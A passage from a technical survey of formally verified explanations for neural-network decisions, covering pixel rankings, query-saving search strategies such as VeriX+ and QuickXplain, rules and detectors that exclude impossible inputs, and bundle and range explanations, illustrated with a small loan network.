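Each freed feature uses up some of the network's margin for its decision, so the procedure can free more features before a counterexample appears if it starts with those that use up the least. The rankings below are all meant to identify these features before the first query. A bad ranking can make the explanation longer but not insufficient, because the verifier still checks every step.

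Bassan and Katz rank the features with LIME scores. VeriX ranks pixels by changing one at a time, running the network on the altered image, and measuring how far the network's confidence in the original class drops. This takes one run of the network per pixel and no verifier queries. For traffic signs, VeriX sets the pixel to 0. MNIST backgrounds are already 0, so there it swaps black and white instead. With this order, the average MNIST explanation had 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. On traffic signs the reduction was smaller, from 384 to 357. Wu and colleagues also computed 100 explanations with random orders for each of ten digits, and the explanation from VeriX's order was almost always shorter.

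The VeriX ranking doesn't match the guarantee, though, because turning a black pixel white is a far larger change than the 5% that the explanation has to withstand. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor program, VeriX+, that ranks pixels by the effect of a change of that size. For each pixel, it lets that pixel vary by up to ε, fixes all the others, and propagates the resulting range of values through the network layer by layer to get a lower bound on the output for the original class. The pixels with the highest lower bounds go first, since changing them lowers that output the least. The program computes all the bounds in parallel because none depends on another.

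In the loan network with ε = 0.75, h ranges from 0.25 to 1 and y from 0.75 to 1.5 when x1 varies. The range of y is the same when x2 or x3 varies, so the ranking is a three-way tie. The VeriX ranking is also a tie, because setting any one feature to 0 lowers y by 1. Both tests vary one feature at a time, so neither can show that feature 3 is worth more than the other two.

On images, the new order helped most where the old one had produced large explanations. The average explanation fell from 529 to 334 pixels for one traffic-sign network and from 589 to 466 for a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, but only from 187 to 180 on MNIST. Wu and colleagues speculate that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they did not compute a lower bound to check this.

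### Skipping queries with a known answer

Bassan and Katz reduce the verifier's work in three ways. The first reuses the contrastive singletons and pairs that their second thread finds while bounding the size of the smallest explanation. The one-pass procedure can keep every singleton without a verifier call, and once it frees one member of a pair, it can keep the other without a call too.

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the pairs are {1,3} and {2,3}. If the procedure tries feature 3 first and frees it, the pairs then require it to keep features 1 and 2, so it makes one query instead of three. The second thread also makes queries to find the pairs, but these take little compute.

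### Freeing a batch with one query

The second way to save verifier calls is to free several features at a time. Suppose the verifier shows that freeing features 1 to 50 together cannot change the decision. By monotonicity, freeing any subset of them cannot change it either, so this one query replaces 50 queries in the one-pass procedure, all of which would have returned UNSAT. A SAT answer shows that at least one feature in the batch has to stay fixed, but not which one, because the counterexample may have changed all of them.

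With a perfect ranking, the one-pass procedure would get a run of UNSAT answers followed by a run of SAT answers, and a binary search could find the point where they switch. Bassan and Katz's program first tries to free the first half of the ordered features. If the verifier returns UNSAT, that half is free, and the search moves on to the rest. If it returns SAT, the search tries a smaller batch from the same starting point. The search ends at the first feature that has to stay in the explanation. Real rankings are imperfect, so some later features may also be free, and the program starts a new binary search over them. The final explanation is the same as the one-pass procedure would find with the same order.

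Each search identifies one kept feature and takes about log₂ n queries for n features. With k features kept, the total is roughly

k × log₂ n, against n for the one-pass procedure.

For 784 pixels, log₂ n is about 9.6, so binary search makes fewer queries than testing pixels one at a time only if the explanation keeps fewer than about 80 pixels. This limit is slightly too low because later searches cover fewer pixels. If the ranking were perfect and all the kept pixels came last, the limit would be about 145. VeriX's MNIST explanations averaged more than 180 pixels for fully connected networks, above both limits, and 106 for a convolutional network, between the two.

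Counting queries also slightly overstates the method's advantage. A query that frees 392 pixels at once is as hard as the one-pass procedure's 392nd query, if that query also has 392 pixels free. The 391 earlier queries it replaces all had fewer pixels free and were probably easier.

### Searching next to a known counterexample

The third saving makes queries easier instead of fewer. When the verifier returns SAT for a feature, it also returns a counterexample, in which the values of the free features helped to change the decision. Bassan and Katz suspected that misclassified inputs tend to lie close together, so their program fixes the free features at those values in the next queries instead of letting them take any value. For each unsettled feature, it then checks whether changing that feature alone, with all other unfreed features at their original values, can alter the decision. They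 call this local-singleton search.

In the loan network with the order 3, 1, 2, the procedure frees feature 3, then tries feature 1 and gets the counterexample (0, 1, 0). For feature 2, it fixes x3 at 0, returns x1 to 1, and lets only x2 vary. The input to h is 1 + x2 − 1 = x2, which is never negative, so h is always active and y = x2 − 0.5. At x2 = 0, y is −0.5 and the loan is refused, so feature 2 has to stay in the explanation. The ordinary query for feature 2 would have left both x2 and x3 free.

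A SAT answer here is as conclusive as one from a full query, because the input it finds is a genuine counterexample. An UNSAT answer is inconclusive, since other values of the free features might still give a counterexample, so the feature still needs a full query. As a compromise, Bassan and Katz suggest letting the free features vary within a small neighbourhood of the counterexample.

### What an hour on each digit achieved

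Bassan and Katz tested the three savings on the same small networks and low-confidence images they used for their bound on the size of the smallest explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2019 program was unavailable, so Bassan and Katz wrote their own version, with Marabou as the verifier and the same LIME order, and gave both methods an hour per image. On MNIST, the new method decided whether to keep or free 40.4% more features on average, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller at the end of the hour. It also timed out on 10% fewer images.

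The explanations differ in size because the methods differ in speed. All three savings only skip or simplify queries whose answers are already determined, so both methods would have reached the same explanations if they had run to the end. Most MNIST runs were unfinished after an hour, and by then the slower method had freed fewer pixels. The paper's introduction says the method often runs 40% faster, but the experiment measured how many features each method settled in an hour. Because the remaining queries are the hardest, settling 40% more features in that time does not show how much sooner a run would finish.

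Bassan and Katz then switched off one saving at a time and found that each of them helped. Local-singleton search did the most to increase the number of settled features, and binary search did the most to shrink the explanation early in the run. Binary search can need more than 784 queries on images like these, but its first few searches can free hundreds of pixels. A run that stops after an hour benefits from those and may never reach the later searches that each settle a single pixel. The singletons, pairs and local search also help binary search, because it restarts one less time for every kept pixel they identify.

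### Halving without starting again

VeriX+ avoids the restarts with a different search. It splits the ordered features into two halves and tries to free the first, then the second. If a half can't be freed as a whole, VeriX+ splits it in two and repeats the process inside it, down to single features. It finishes with the earlier features before moving to the later ones, so the result is again the same as for the one-pass procedure.

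If the network is robust within the whole ball, two queries are enough. In the worst case every feature has to stay, and working through the algorithm for 784 pixels gives 1,295 queries, or about 1.7 per pixel. For a case in between, suppose an MNIST explanation keeps 187 pixels and a perfect ranking puts them all last. The one-pass procedure makes 784 queries, the search that restarts after each kept pixel makes about 1,070, and the recursive search makes about 320. If the ranking is imperfect, the kept pixels are scattered and the recursive search needs more queries.

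VeriX+ also saves time by changing the order of its solver calls. For each query, both VeriX and VeriX+ make a separate Marabou call for each rival class. With ten classes, an UNSAT answer takes nine calls, but a SAT answer takes only one if the first rival tried is one that can win. VeriX+ therefore tries the rivals in order of the network's confidence in them, so for a digit that looks a bit like an 8, it tries 8 first. This change alone cut the average time by 12% on the smaller MNIST network and by 36% on the slower CIFAR-10 network, and the explanations stayed the same.

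The two changes work well together. On the convolutional MNIST network, the recursive search cut the average time from 399 seconds to 46, a factor of 8.6. It must make at least one query for each of the 106 kept pixels, so it reduced the number of queries by at most a factor of 7.4. The queries it avoided must therefore have been slower than average, probably because most were UNSAT and took all nine solver calls.

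### QuickXplain step by step

The recursive search still depends on the traversal order, because it drops an early feature whenever it can, even if that later forces it to keep several others. QuickXplain, which Junker published in 2004 for constraint problems that have no solution, is less tied to the order. Huang and Marques-Silva had already adapted it to explanations but ran experiments only with the one-pass procedure. The VeriX+ version needs fewer queries than theirs because it does not retest a lone feature when an earlier answer has already settled whether it can be dropped.

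The algorithm starts with all features as candidates and splits them into two halves.

1. If the verifier shows that the first half can go as a whole, free it and continue with the second half.
2. If not, test whether the second half can go as a whole. If so, free it and continue with the first half.
3. If neither can go, each half contains at least one feature that has to stay. Search the first half while the whole second half remains fixed, then search the second half with only the survivors of the first half fixed.

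A single remaining candidate takes one query, unless step 3 has already shown that it must stay. In the loan network, the one-pass procedure returned {1,2} with the order 3, 1, 2. QuickXplain with the same order runs as follows.

| Candidates | Half tried | Features still fixed | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | {3,1} | {2} | SAT | try the other half |
| 3, 1, 2 | {2} | {1,3} | UNSAT | free 2 |
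| 3, 1 | {3} | {1} | SAT | try the other half |
| 3, 1 | {1} | {3} | UNSAT | free 1 |
| 3 | {3} | none | SAT | keep 3; explanation {3} |

QuickXplain finds the smallest explanation, with five queries instead of three. The one-pass procedure freed feature 3 because it came first. QuickXplain found that features 3 and 1 could not both be freed, then tested whether feature 2 could be freed before returning to the first half. In this network it arrives at {3} from every order, but in general it guarantees only a subset-minimal explanation. For 784 pixels, it needs 10 queries if every pixel can be freed and 1,566 if none can.

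### Sizes and times for VeriX+

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX+ with Marabou on two networks for each of three image collections. One network had two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the other had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 neurons. They used the first 100 test images, excluding those on which the network was robust within the ball. Free pixels could change by up to 5% on MNIST and up to 1% on the others. The table gives the average number of pixels per explanation and the average time. Both versions of VeriX+ in the table use the new order and the confidence ranking.

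| Network | VeriX | VeriX+, recursive search | VeriX+, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 px, 92 s | 180 px, 28 s | 179 px, 32 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 px, 439 s | 101 px, 42 s | 101 px, 47 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 px, 615 s | 334 px, 150 s | 333 px, 196 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 px, 1,898 s | 356 px, 251 s | 355 px, 330 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 px, 438 s | 466 px, 239 s | 466 px, 317 s |
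| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 px, 1,617 s | 554 px, 371 s | 553 px, 482 s |

Wu and colleagues present QuickXplain as a slower method that gives smaller explanations. With the old VeriX order, this was true on traffic signs, where it shortened the explanations for the fully connected network from 529 to 485 pixels. With the new order, it saved less than one pixel on average on every network and took 12% to 33% longer. A user with a good ranking has little reason to choose it over the recursive search.

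The new order can also make queries harder, because it frees more pixels. When Wu and colleagues combined it with the one-pass procedure, explaining the convolutional networks for traffic signs and photographs took 9% and 12% longer than with the old order. With the recursive search, the new order was faster on all six networks. More free pixels mean longer runs of UNSAT answers, which the recursive search can replace with a few queries.

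These are large improvements, but on very small networks. All six have only 20 ReLUs, and for traffic signs Wu and colleagues kept only the 10 most common of the 43 classes. The CIFAR-10 explanations still contain about half of the pixels in each photograph. A better order can nevertheless make an explanation more useful to a reader. For one 30 mph sign, the VeriX explanation had 276 pixels, many scattered over the background, while the VeriX+ explanation had 117, concentrated on the middle of the sign and especially on the number.

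### Running queries in parallel

Each query usually depends on the answers to earlier ones, however a program arranges them. In *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024), Izza, Huang and colleagues trace this to the origin of the algorithms. The one-pass procedure, QuickXplain and several related algorithms come from research on finding a minimal set of constraints that contradict each other, and they were mostly sequential from the start. An explanation is such a set, because the fixed features contradict the claim that the decision changes. With thousands of features and a slow verifier, running thousands of queries in sequence becomes the bottleneck, so Izza and colleagues worked on parallel algorithms for models with very large numbers of features. They rely on robustness tools to handle networks with a few hundred neurons, and regard the number of inputs as the key remaining limit.

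Several processors can each test whether a different feature can be removed from the current sufficient set. By monotonicity, a feature needed in the current set is also needed in any smaller sufficient set, so every SAT answer is final and the program can keep all those features at once. It can act on only one UNSAT answer per round, because features that can each be removed alone cannot always be removed together. In the loan network, starting with all three features fixed, any one can be removed, but if all three were removed, the decision would no longer be guaranteed. The program therefore removes one and tests the other two again. Starting from {1,2}, both tests return SAT, so one round finishes the explanation.

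Parallel processors can also speed up the search for a batch. With 15 processors, a program can test 15 batches of different lengths at once, all starting from the first unsettled feature, and free the longest one that gets an UNSAT answer. Each round narrows the search by a factor of about 16, so finding the first kept pixel among 784 takes three rounds, compared with about ten for a binary search. The parallel search uses up to 45 queries instead of ten, and each round lasts as long as its slowest query unless the program can stop early.

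A good search strategy still matters with parallel hardware. Izza and colleagues also tested a restarting binary search, and Wu and colleagues point out that it always needed more queries than there were features, as the estimate for long explanations predicts. Wu and colleagues suggest combining their search with the parallel techniques. The two should be compatible, since their search removes queries and the parallel techniques spread the remaining ones over more processors, but neither makes a single query on a large network easier.

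## Impossible and unlikely inputs, 2022–2024

A sufficient explanation must hold for every combination of values that the free features can take, including many that never occur. In a medical dataset, a verifier can combine "male" with "pregnant", and in an image it can fill the free pixels with noise. One such counterexample is enough to force a feature into the explanation.

Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features, "is pregnant" and "is a woman", and answers "yes" when both have the same value. For a pregnant woman, the explanation has to contain both features, because the classifier answers "no" for a pregnant man and for a woman who is not pregnant. If we exclude pregnant men, every pregnant person is a woman, so "is pregnant" is sufficient by itself. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, use a classifier of this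 form to show that explanations can be needlessly long when they ignore constraints on which inputs are possible.

A small ball around the input also excludes many impossible combinations, but it excludes every real input farther away too. Rules and detectors are meant to describe which inputs are possible at any distance from the original.

### Adding known rules to the query

Let R(x) be a formula that is true for every possible input. A set S is sufficient under the rules R if

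for all x: (x_i = v_i for every i in S) and R(x) ⟹ N(x) = c.

The verifier now searches for an input that agrees with v on S, satisfies R and gets a different decision. Many rules are easy to write as linear constraints. If p and w are 0-or-1 features for "is pregnant" and "is a woman", the rule is w − p ≥ 0. A feature with four categories is usually encoded as four 0-or-1 inputs, exactly one of which is 1, so the rule is that they add up to 1. Without this rule, the verifier could put a patient in two categories at once. Bassan and colleagues note that a verifier can solve a query exactly if the network and the conditions on its inputs and outputs are all piecewise linear, so such rules cause no difficulty in principle.

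Suppose the lender knows that x3 is never below x1. The table shows how this changes the explanations for the applicant (1, 1, 1).

| Features held at 1 | Lowest y without the rule | Lowest y with x3 ≥ x1 | Result with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | −0.5 | not sufficient |
| {1} | −0.5 | 0.5 | subset-minimal |
| {2} | −0.5 | −0.5 | not sufficient |
| {3} | 0.5 | 0.5 | subset-minimal |
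| {1,2} | 0.5 | 1.5 | sufficient, but feature 2 is superfluous |

The rule excludes the counterexample (1, 0, 0), which had kept {1} from being sufficient. With x1 = 1, x3 must also be 1, so y is at least 0.5. The set {1} is now sufficient, so {1,2} is no longer minimal.

Marques-Silva points out that the duality between explanations and contrastive sets still holds after the change. The explanations are now {1} and {3}, so the only minimal contrastive set is {1,3}. The other one, {2,3}, is no longer contrastive because x3 cannot fall while x1 stays at 1. Feature 2 no longer belongs to any minimal explanation or minimal contrastive set.

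### Why explanations tend to get shorter

A set of features that is sufficient over all inputs is also sufficient over the possible ones. We can therefore take any subset-minimal explanation found without the rules, add the rules, and run the one-pass procedure on its features alone, which can only remove features. Gorji and Rubin used this argument to prove that every explanation found without the rules contains one that is valid with them, so adding the rules never makes the smallest explanation longer.

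The length of an explanation depends on how the classifier incorporates the rules that make some inputs impossible. Gorji and Rubin treat an impossible input as one on which the classifier has no defined answer. To explain a "yes", they count such inputs as "yes" too, so none of them can be a counterexample. Having the classifier answer "no" for impossible inputs, which may seem more natural, makes every one of them a counterexample and lengthens the explanations. When they tried this second approach on the case of a patient with a head injury, the only explanation listed the value of nearly every feature.

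That patient came from a study of 6,945 cases, for which Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict recovery. Without rules, the explanation had four conditions, two of which were that the patient was not in age group 6 and not in age group 7. The rule that each patient belongs to exactly one category also allowed a three-condition explanation, with "is in age group 1" in place of those two. This explanation is shorter but covers fewer patients, and Gorji and Rubin saw no general reason to prefer either.

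Adding a rule that excludes some inputs never makes the smallest explanation longer, but it can make a single run of the one-pass procedure return a longer one. For example, a network with three 0/1 features might answer "yes" exactly when x3 = 1, and a rule might exclude (1, 1, 0). For the input (1, 1, 1), the only explanation without the rule is {3}. With the rule and the order 3, 1, 2, the procedure frees feature 3, because x1 = x2 = 1 now forces x3 = 1, and must then keep features 1 and 2. The result, {1,2}, is longer and contains only features that have no effect on the network's output.

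### Mining rules from a dataset

Some constraints are obvious, such as Marques-Silva's example that an elephant cannot have wings, but he says that in most cases they are unknown. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract constraints from the training data. Their program removes the class column and treats one value of one feature as the class. It then uses an optimising SAT solver to list short if-then rules that every row obeys, and repeats this for the other values and features. One rule for census data is "if the relationship is husband, the status is married".

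Yu and colleagues tested the method on 24 public datasets, which they turned into 62 by dividing numerical features into 4, 5 or 6 intervals. The program found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average and took less than 30 seconds on 59 of the 62. They limited the rules to five conditions because longer ones seldom helped shorten an explanation, although on the *recidivism* data a quarter of the rules that helped with neural networks were longer.

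The next table shows the average length of the shortest explanations for binarized neural networks, the type of network that Narodytska and colleagues used to test Anchors.

| Dataset | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
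| lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

With the rules, sufficient explanations became 37% to 60% shorter. The average time to compute one for a neural network, over all datasets, fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds. For boosted trees, the average rose from 80 to 82 milliseconds, although Yu and colleagues report a clear speed-up there too.

The contrastive sets became longer because a counterexample has to satisfy the rules. In one of the paper's examples, a simple model predicts an income below $50,000 for a separated man who lives outside a family. Without rules, changing his marital status to "married" alters the prediction, so marital status alone is a contrastive set. One mined rule is that a man outside a family is separated. Under that rule, his marital status and relationship have to change together, which is a more believable way to get the other prediction.

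Rules also make the solver's test of heuristic explanations less strict. On the binarized networks, the share of explanations that were sufficient rose from 7% to 70% for Anchors, from 8% to 48% for LIME and from 59% to 95% for SHAP. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from combinations of feature values absent from the data. SHAP's share was high partly because Yu and colleagues included every feature whose score supported the decision, and most of the resulting sets were much longer than necessary.

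### When a mined rule is false

The rule about the separated man comes from a table of six people and is false in general, since a man who lives outside a family may be single. The explanation based on it, "male and not in a family", still holds for single men because the model gives them the same prediction. Both the rule and the explanation would fail for a married man who lives apart from his wife.

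In the loan network, if the rule x3 ≥ x1 held for past applicants only by chance, a new applicant could have the values (1, 0, 0). The network would refuse this person even though {1} had been proved sufficient for approval. The proof would still be correct, but it would cover only applicants who satisfy the rule.

Rules can also make a proof vacuous. The network approves the applicant (1, 1, 0) with y = 0.5, but this applicant breaks the rule x3 ≥ x1. If we fix x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, no input satisfies the rule, so the verifier returns UNSAT and {1,3} appears to be sufficient, even though the network refuses (1, 0, 0), which has the same two values. Yu and colleagues' results assume that the input being explained obeys the rules, so a program should check this before making any queries.

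The rules were more than 99% accurate on held-out data, but the guarantee doesn't cover a real person whose data breaks even one rule. If a dataset yields 2,000 rules and just under 1% of new rows break each one, a new row breaks 15 to 20 rules on average. This is a rough estimate from averages, and the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual rows or datasets.

As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues show the user the rules that an explanation depends on. Their program removes one rule at a time and checks whether the explanation is still sufficient. The rules it cannot remove form a minimal set, and a person can judge whether they are believable. This takes up to one query per rule, which is fast on their networks but would be slow where a single query takes minutes.

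### Explanations that only restate a rule

In the example with the rule against (1, 1, 0), the explanation {1,2} reflected only the rule, not the network. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be very many of them. Suppose a classifier with n yes-or-no features returns the value of the last one, and a rule makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. With 21 features all equal to 1, any 10 of the first 20 are sufficient, which gives 184,756 explanations besides the obvious one, {21}.

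Their solution compares explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that have the explanation's values. A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient set for which no other sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more. In the loan network with x3 ≥ x1, {1} covers the applicants with x1 = 1, all of whom have x3 = 1. The set {3} covers them and also those with x3 = 1 and a lower x1, so only {3} remains. In the example with 21 features, only feature 21 remains.

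Cooper and Amgoud also define a minimal version, which has no superfluous features, and a preferred version, which keeps one explanation from each group with equal coverage. The preferred version satisfies all seven properties they consider desirable, but it does not always identify the feature the network uses. If x1 and x3 were always equal, {1} and {3} would have the same coverage, and the definition would allow either, even for a network that depends only on x3.

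The new definitions make explanations harder to compute. A program can confirm that an explanation is subset-minimal just by trying to remove each of its features. Confirming that no other explanation has greater coverage requires ruling out explanations that may share no features with it, as {3} shares none with {1}. Cooper and Amgoud proved that the coverage check is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the complementary class to Σ₂ᵖ. Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most n such checks for n features.

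One proposal makes the problem tractable by checking an explanation against a sample, such as the training data, instead of all possible inputs. For a sample with m rows and n features, the time to find a subset-minimal explanation grows in proportion to m × n², and the time to find a coverage-based one grows in proportion to m² × n². The method needs no verifier and no access to the model's internals.

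Explanations computed from a sample are not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside it. In one example, a classifier answers "yes" if features 1 and 2 are both 1 or features 3 and 4 are both 1. In a sample of six rows, feature 1 alone appears to be sufficient, because no row combines a 1 for feature 1 with a 0 for feature 2. Explanations of different decisions can also conflict. If a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is not one because it lays eggs, both explanations apply to a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs.

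As a program mines more rules, its explanations get closer to sample-based ones. If it mined every rule consistent with the data, however long, it would exclude every combination of feature values not in the data, and its explanations would be exactly the sample-based ones. The limit on rule length therefore affects the strength of the guarantee as well as the running time.

### Adding a detector

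Short rules work for columns such as status and relationship, but nobody can list the rules that make 784 pixels look like a digit. A common alternative is to train a second model, a detector, that outputs 1 for inputs that resemble the data and 0 for all others. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study what this does to the difficulty of computing explanations. With a detector π, the verifier searches for an x such that

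(x_i = v_i for every i in S) and π(x) = 1 and N(x) ≠ c.

If the detector is a ReLU network, its neurons become constraints in the same way as the classifier's, and the two networks share the input variables. We can also merge them into one network. Let f be the classifier's answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To explain a "yes", we can use the merged output

g = 1 − max(0, π − f),

which is 0 only if the detector accepts the input and the classifier answers "no". To explain a "no", we can use g = max(0, π + f − 1), which is 1 only if the detector accepts the input and the classifier answers "yes". In both cases, a rejected input gets the same answer as the input being explained, so it cannot be a counterexample. The ordinary procedure then works on g.

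Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector itself. This is because a classifier can answer "yes" for the input being explained and "no" for every other input. Any other input that has the same values for a set of features and that the detector accepts is then a counterexample, so whether the set is sufficient depends entirely on the detector.

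Excluding unlikely inputs makes explanations harder to compute, especially for simple classifiers. A decision tree may be enough to tell images of 0 from images of 1, and we can find a subset-minimal explanation for it in polynomial time. But recognising whether an image shows a 0 or a 1 at all may require a deep network, and the same task becomes NP-hard when we use such a network to exclude other images. For a perceptron, adding a neural network detector takes the problem of finding a smallest sufficient explanation from polynomial time to Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as for a neural network.

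If the classifier is a neural network, adding a detector that is also a neural network does not change the worst-case complexity class. But the detector adds neurons to every query, which can slow the solver dramatically, as Queiroz and colleagues found when they added a single layer of 16 neurons.

Amir and colleagues call a type of model self-aligned if a single model of that type can always combine a classifier and a detector. Neural networks are self-aligned, as the merged output g shows, and so are decision diagrams that never check a feature twice on one path, which include decision trees. Perceptrons are not, unless P = NP. A perceptron compares one weighted sum with a threshold, so a classifier and a detector together can require a sum to equal a target. Finding a smallest contrastive set then includes the NP-complete problem of choosing numbers that add up to an exact total. Merging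 the models still requires a detector, and the paper describes obtaining one as very challenging in both theory and practice.

### What each limit guarantees

Refaeli and colleagues give a general condition for sufficiency, that the decision must stay the same for every input in a chosen set of completions. The ball, the rules and the detector are three ways to choose that set.

| Limit | Inputs the proof covers | Main weakness | Effect on queries |
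|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | all within ε of the original | no guarantee for real inputs farther away | usually easier |
| Rules | all that obey the rules | real inputs may break a rule | a few more constraints, sometimes faster |
| Detector | all that the detector accepts | the detector may reject real inputs | a second model in every query |

Only the ball has a boundary that the user can state exactly without learning anything from data. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls such distance limits necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models. Rules are the better choice for tabular data, where people can read and reject them, and users can combine them with a ball.

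When in doubt, it is safer to exclude too few inputs than too many. If a detector accepts noise, the verifier may find counterexamples among the noise, and the explanation gets longer but remains valid for real inputs. If the detector rejects real inputs, the explanation may be too short and fail for them. Rules that are too weak or too strong cause the same two problems.

Changing the limit later can also make a minimal explanation non-minimal, as happened to {1,2} in the loan network. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, lets users keep adding constraints, so it does not require its explanations to be subset-minimal.

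Another option is to weight inputs by their probability instead of excluding any. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) treats strict and probabilistic explanations in one framework. In the probabilistic version that Marques-Silva describes, a set of features is good enough if its precision, which Anchors estimates by sampling, reaches a chosen threshold. Unlikely counterexamples then have little effect, but as with Anchors, the explanation can have exceptions and depends on the assumed distribution.

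This version also loses monotonicity. The loan network approves the applicant (1, 1, 0). If the features vary independently and uniformly, fixing only x2 = 1 gives a 7/8 probability of approval, and also fixing x3 = 0 lowers it to 1/2. Adding a feature can therefore make a good explanation fail, so a program can no longer prove that an explanation is minimal by removing one feature at a time.

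## Groups of features, value ranges and chosen alternatives, 2023–2026

Rules about which inputs are possible shorten explanations of tabular data, but explanations of images still contain hundreds of pixels. People can't read a set that large as a reason, even if a verifier can prove it sufficient. Bassan and Katz say that users may find explanations built from single features too low-level. Rocha Filho and colleagues cite a 1956 psychology paper by George Miller, which estimated that people can keep about seven items in mind.

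Sufficient explanations have other problems besides length. The explanation "x3 = 1" applies only to applicants with exactly that value, and an explanation that rules out every other class gives little information about the one mistake a user fears most. Since 2023, researchers have tried grouping features, widening the fixed values into ranges, and ruling out only one alternative class.

### Explaining with bundles

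A bundle is a group of features that the program keeps or frees as one unit. Bassan and Katz divide all the features into bundles that do not overlap. A set E of bundles is a bundle explanation if

for all x: (x_i = v_i for every feature i in every bundle of E) ⟹ N(x) = c.

A set E of feature bundles is sufficient if fixing the features in those bundles guarantees the network's decision, even when every feature in the remaining, free bundles can independently take any allowed value. The union of the bundles in E is therefore a sufficient explanation in the ordinary sense. Bassan and Katz mention another definition, in which a free bundle changes only in a coordinated way, as when a whole patch gets darker, but leave it for future work. That definition would exclude many counterexamples, so the union might not be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

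The one-pass procedure works the same way on bundles as on features, with one query per bundle. The result is minimal in that no whole bundle can be removed, but single features inside a bundle may still be superfluous. Suppose we divide the loan network's features into the bundles {1} and {2,3} and explain the approval of (1, 1, 1). The procedure can free {1} because fixing features 2 and 3 is sufficient, but it cannot free {2,3} because fixing only feature 1 is not. It therefore returns {2,3} whichever bundle it tests first, although feature 3 alone is sufficient.

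A program could remove feature 2 by running the one-pass procedure again on the features inside the kept bundles. For an image, this would require one query per pixel in those bundles and leave the scattered pixels that the bundles were meant to avoid.

Bassan and Katz compared bundles with single pixels on their two small networks, using the same 100 low-confidence images per collection and the same one-hour limit.

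| | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, bundles | Fashion-MNIST, pixels | Fashion-MNIST, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished within an hour | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average seconds | 3,264.5 | 115.3 | 140.8 | 119.6 |
| Ratio to the smallest pixel explanation, at most | 1.61 | 5.13 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Ratio to the smallest bundle explanation, at most | – | 1.49 | – | 1.15 |

No run with bundles timed out. This was a large gain on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the runs without bundles had all finished too, and bundles saved only about 20 seconds.

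The tradeoff was a worse approximation ratio, which bounds how many times larger an explanation can be than the smallest one. Bassan and Katz report that it worsened by 352% on MNIST and 39% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are percentage-point differences between the ratios, so the MNIST bound became about 3.2 times as large, not the 4.5 times that a 352% increase would imply.

Part of this loss probably comes from the lower bound on the smallest explanation. When freeing one bundle can alter the decision, every explanation must include at least one of its pixels, so the bound counts one pixel for that bundle, even if the network needs ten. The explanations may therefore be much closer to the smallest possible size than 5.13 suggests, but we can't tell from this experiment how close they are.

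Bassan and Katz formed the bundles in their images with quickshift, a segmentation method that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Quickshift uses only the image, not the network, so the segmentation determines the outlines in a bundle explanation. If the decision depends on a few pixels at the edge of a sleeve, the explanation must include the whole segment containing them, and another segmentation could give a differently shaped explanation of the same decision. A reader who sees a whole sleeve highlighted may conclude that the network recognises sleeves, but the proof does not establish this.

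Text has an advantage over images because words are natural units for explanations, as in those by La Malfa and colleagues. For images, Bassan and Katz judged the bundle explanations less complex and more comprehensible from a sample of pictures, but did not test this on users. They chose inputs that the network classified with high confidence to get smaller explanations.

### Ranges instead of exact values

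Rocha Filho and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation that applies to patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old. It would be more informative if it also held for heights from 175 to 185 cm and ages from 50 to 60. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues had proposed such explanations in 2023 under the name of inflated explanations. Each kept feature i gets a range from a_i to b_i that contains its original value, and the guarantee becomes

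for all x: (a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every i in S) ⟹ N(x) = c.

As Rocha Filho and colleagues describe it, the 2023 method starts from a subset-minimal explanation and moves one end of one range outwards in small steps. After each step, a solver checks whether the decision is still guaranteed. When a check fails, the method keeps the last value that passed. Small steps require many queries, but a large step can jump past the true limit, so the range ends up narrower than it could be.

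Rocha Filho and colleagues replace the steps with one optimisation problem for each end of a range. To find the lower end for feature i, a MILP solver looks for the largest x_i, no greater than v_i, at which the network can make a different decision. The other kept features stay within their current ranges, and the free features can take any value. The range can start just above this value, because everything from there up to v_i is safe. If there is no solution, the range extends to the lowest allowed value. For the upper end, the solver looks for the smallest such x_i that is no less than v_i.

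For the loan explanation {3}, the solver maximises x3 subject to h + x3 − 0.5 ≤ 0. Since h is at least 0, the maximum is 0.5, and "x3 = 1" widens to "x3 above 0.5". Every kept feature is still necessary after the widening, because a counterexample that appears when we drop a feature from the exact-value explanation also fits the wider ranges of the others.

This method, Onestep, has a weakness that appears with the explanation {1,2}. Here x3 is free and can fall to 0, so approval requires x1 + x2 to be above 1.5. If the program widens feature 1 first, with x2 fixed at 1, the range of x1 extends down to 0.5. Then x2 has to stay at exactly 1, so the explanation doesn't cover any applicant with x2 = 0.99.

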